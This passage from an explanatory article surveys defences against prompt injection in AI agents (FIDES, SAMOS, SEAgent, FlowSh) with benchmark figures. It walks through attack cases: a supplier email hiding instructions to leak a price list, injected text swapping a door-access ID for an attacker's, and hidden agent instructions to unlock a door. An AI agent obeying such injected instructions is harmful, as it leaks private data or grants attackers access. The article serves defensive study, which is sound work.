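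When the agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter value for each part of the label. The result is untrusted if either item is, and only people allowed to read both items may read it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used, so the simplest version treats everything the model writes as derived from everything it has read. The context then has a single running label, which can only become stricter.

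*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. The other allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it. Microsoft's 2026 design can allow an outgoing message that meets either condition. Its sample policy for Teams, the company's chat application, allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel is permitted to read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

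### One message refused, another allowed

Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer an email from Sam, an outside supplier. Sam's email contains hidden instructions to include the company's internal price list in the reply, but only Alex and a colleague, Priya, may read that list. The table applies Microsoft's sample policy to this case.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read it | Decision |
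|---|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | Trusted | Anyone | None needed |
| The agent reads Sam's email | Untrusted | Alex and Sam | Allowed |
| The agent opens the price list | Untrusted | Alex | Allowed |
| The agent tries to message Sam | Untrusted | Alex | Stopped unless Alex approves |

The agent may open the price list because reading a file sends nothing out. The message fails both conditions because the context is untrusted and Sam isn't allowed to read everything in it.

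In a second session, the agent has the same tools and reads the same email, but ignores the hidden instructions and never opens the price list. The context is still untrusted, but Alex and Sam may both read it, so the reply goes out without a prompt. A hostile email could still make the reply rude or wrong, but the reply would not reveal anything to Sam that the policy was meant to protect. A static check would have flagged both sessions.

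The policy would also allow Alex to send Sam the price list on purpose, provided the agent had read nothing untrusted first. Costa and colleagues reason that a release from a trusted context is intentional, since no attacker could have caused it. But the model might have misunderstood Alex and attached the wrong file. A company worried about such mistakes could require both conditions, though this would lead to more prompts.

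The same approach stops the GitHub leak, because it blocks an agent that has read both a public issue and private code from posting publicly. It is less restrictive than Invariant's limit of one repository per session, since a developer could work in two private repositories at once.

### Getting labels from existing servers

GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The server puts the labels in a general metadata field that older hosts can ignore.

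Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none. Somebody has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and choose or write a policy. An easier option is to infer labels from MCP's optional hints, treating the results of open-world tools as untrusted and those of tools that require a login as private. Under this scheme, a read-only, open-world tool may run only if all its arguments are public. That would stop `web_fetch` from leaking a private file in a web address.

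Support is still experimental. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, so far enforces the policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft has also built the labels into Agent Framework, its library for building agents.

### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context

With one running label, a single outside email can restrict the rest of a session. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, avoids some of these restrictions by storing untrusted results in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. The agent can then forward an email, for example, without putting its text in the main model's context.

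Some tasks require a model to read the contents of a variable. FIDES can send the variable to a second model that has no tools, and store the answer in another variable. The developer can restrict that answer to yes or no. This is enough for the main model to determine whether an email contains a meeting request, and it leaves an attacker very little room for instructions. The second model can then extract the date and the guests for the calendar tool.

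An attacker may still falsify those details. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates this against CaMeL, a system with a similar split between two models. A homeowner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Injected text in the message replaces her ID with the attacker's. The agent calls the tools the homeowner intended, but gives the attacker access. To prevent this, a policy has to require trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision to call the tool.

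### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o as the model. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never against FIDES with the checks on.

The zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right. But the researchers labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks target as untrusted, and an operator would not have a list of those fields.

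Security cost a lot of usefulness. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% when the researchers added checks to the ordinary agent, and FIDES recovered only about eight points of the loss. Some failures were correct under the policy, because many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy exists to stop untrusted files from directing payments. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks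 instead of 41%, so completion would probably fall less with current models.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair to labels. Products designed with security in mind usually ask a person to approve every consequential call, so the researchers measured how much an agent could do without asking. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such call completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

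Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It tells the model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

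Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction has approved whatever follows from it. The evaluation assumes that people would catch malicious actions, but that is hard to accept given the results of Anthropic's test with planted commands.

Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, where between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks hijacked the ordinary agent. It needed no approvals there, but the tasks suited it well because the agent had to upvote a post or add a comment, and could do either without reading what strangers had written.

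### SAMOS labels tools instead of data

SAMOS, a system from Brown University described in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), labels only the tools, which avoids the work of labelling every email and file. Each tool has one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for where it writes, and each label is either high or low. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files and programs that the tool needs. All calls pass through a gateway that tracks the session's level.

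In the GitHub attack, the agent first reads a public issue, which sets the session to low. The gateway then blocks the agent from reading a private repository. Microsoft's design would allow that read and stop the later post. SAMOS therefore intervenes earlier, but it would also stop an agent from checking private code to understand a public bug report, even if the agent was not going to post anything.

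The main weakness of labelling tools is that one tool can handle data of different confidentiality. GitHub's file reader, for example, opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it into two tools or having it report the confidentiality of each repository it reads. The second option in effect labels the data, as GitHub's server now does.

SAMOS also has no label for integrity. In the GitHub case, "public" can serve as a label for text written by strangers, but an inbox is both confidential and full of strangers' text. If the inbox had a high confidentiality label, SAMOS could stop its contents from going to a destination with a low one, but it could not distinguish a session that had read a stranger's email from one that had read only a colleague's. Tool labels take much less work to write, and they may be enough for a server whose tools each handle one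 kind of data. Ntousakis tested the idea only on the GitHub case, so there are no figures for how often it blocks legitimate work.

### SEAgent's rules for paths between agents and tools

SEAgent, from January 2026, also labels tools, but it records how information moved between them. It is a mandatory access control framework, so its rules apply to every agent in the system and no agent can waive them.

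*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* introduces the SEAgent framework and defines escalation broadly, as any action outside the smallest set that fulfils a request. Actions include messages to other agents and the arguments of each call. Nobody can write down that smallest set in advance for every request, so SEAgent looks for suspicious paths. The paper derives five attack vectors from the ways instructions can enter or move through an agent system.

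| Attack vector | Source of the harmful instruction or action | SEAgent's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A malicious user | Keeps each user's history separate |
| Indirect prompt injection | The result of a tool call | Blocks paths from unverified outside data to tools that write or execute, if their sensitivity is moderate or high |
| Database poisoning | A document the agent retrieves from a reference database | Blocks paths from unverified databases to any tool above low sensitivity |
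| Confused deputy | A message from another agent | Blocks paths from unverified agents to any tool above low sensitivity |
| Untrusted agent | A third-party agent's own hidden instructions | Same rule as for the confused deputy |

Each tool has five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the calls and messages. A policy specifies a path in this graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

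In one smart-home demonstration, a third-party search agent cannot unlock the front door, but it has hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to do so. SEAgent finds a path from an unverified agent, through the trusted lock agent, to a highly sensitive tool, and blocks the call. Another policy stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, whether or not an outsider was involved.

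In the evaluation, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks using poisoned documents succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases without protection and in none with SEAgent. The paper illustrates the two multi-agent vectors with a case study but has no large benchmark for them.

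SEAgent seemed to reduce the agent's usefulness only slightly on API-Bank, a set of 214 tool-use tasks. It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before writing something. Its accuracy was higher than the unprotected agent's on tasks with one tool or with three or more, but lower on tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). In a second test, SEAgent also used a memory component that selects which earlier messages the agent sees. Accuracy on two-tool tasks then fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, a serious loss that is harder to see in overall accuracy, which fell from 73.0% to 68.3%.

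API-Bank may also be an easy test of false alarms. SEAgent's labelling guide lists sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity, so an agent that reads a stranger's email and replies would match the rule against indirect injection. Microsoft's sample policy allowed Alex's agent to answer Sam because it also checked the recipient. SEAgent's standard rules would stop Email-Bot from doing its main job unless an owner wrote an exception.

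### Labels that spread too far

Because labels only become stricter, a long session may end with everything labeled private and untrusted, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how far label creep spreads among several agents. The simulation used random tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it.

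With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct contact. The coordinator picks up the label of every message it forwards. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped, as did using more agents, although 20 agents in direct contact have 190 links to monitor, compared with ten for five agents. No arrangement eliminated the problem, because a call that needs sensitive data will carry that data's label however the agents are connected. The simulation had no language model, so it measured how labels spread, not how many tasks would fail.

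Labels therefore have to be removed at some point. An owner can start a fresh session, a user can endorse data or approve its release, and software could drop unnecessary labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that the presence of an untrusted email earlier in a session does not prove that it influenced a later call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each call. On AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes, and a policy that used its labels still blocked all 34 attack calls. This is promising, but the guarantee now depends on an estimate, and an attacker could look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

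### Wrong labels at the start

A policy engine will enforce a label even if it is wrong. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the Agent Framework version in May, warned that if a developer forgot to label a tool, the system would treat it as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation instead gives a safer default, untrusted and public, and says that a forgotten tool therefore "fails closed".

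That is true only of integrity, because data is treated as public by default. If the forgotten tool queries the customer database, the confidentiality check will let the agent post the records anywhere. Developers can change the default to private, and probably should if any of their tools handle customer data. They can also run the system without enforcement first to see which calls it would have blocked.

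Trust labels can be wrong too. GitHub's server marks everything from a private repository as trusted, including any customer's bug report that an employee has pasted into an issue. The SEAgent paper suggests that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both false alarms in its evaluation, but that label would also have given anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page a path to sensitive tools.

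SEAgent's developers had a language model propose labels and people correct them. On 80 tools, the model and the reviewers agreed closely overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95), but less so on sensitivity (0.77). The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the reviewers chose moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, SEAgent's rules against injected instructions would not have applied to that tool.

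### Leaks that bypass the check

These systems control only the calls they monitor. FIDES, SAMOS and SEAgent all assume that the tools are trustworthy. If an agent passes a private file to the PDF converter that secretly uploads its input, the policy engine classifies the call as a harmless local conversion and allows it. FIDES also doesn't protect against hostile text in a tool's description, so it might not have stopped Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration.

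Calling a tool can reveal private information even when the tool works as intended. If an agent visits a supplier's website only when a private file contains a signed contract, the supplier can learn about the contract from the visit. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent these indirect leaks, because doing so would mean blocking nearly every outside call after the agent had read anything private.

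Shell commands are harder still, since one command can start a script that opens dozens of files and contacts several servers. No policy engine can reliably predict this from the text of the command. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led paper from November, describes a system that watches the command while it runs in a sandbox and updates the label whenever the command reads a file or receives data from the network. The system holds file changes in a temporary layer until they pass the check. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

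FlowSh also stores labels with files. If an agent saves a stranger's text as a note, the note is still labeled untrusted when a later session reads it through FlowSh. This addresses the problem of old notes in the office example.

Kim and colleagues compared FlowSh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On 17 office-style tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. The researchers also tested 19 attacks on FlowSh without any human approval, letting the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection, and none succeeded. The sample is small, but the result does not depend on the model's ability to resist injection.

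FlowSh still cannot track what a remote server does with data after receiving it, or monitor a tool that runs outside its shell. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access control, and both help with the PDF converter. If the owner runs the converter without network access, the hidden upload fails regardless of the file's label.
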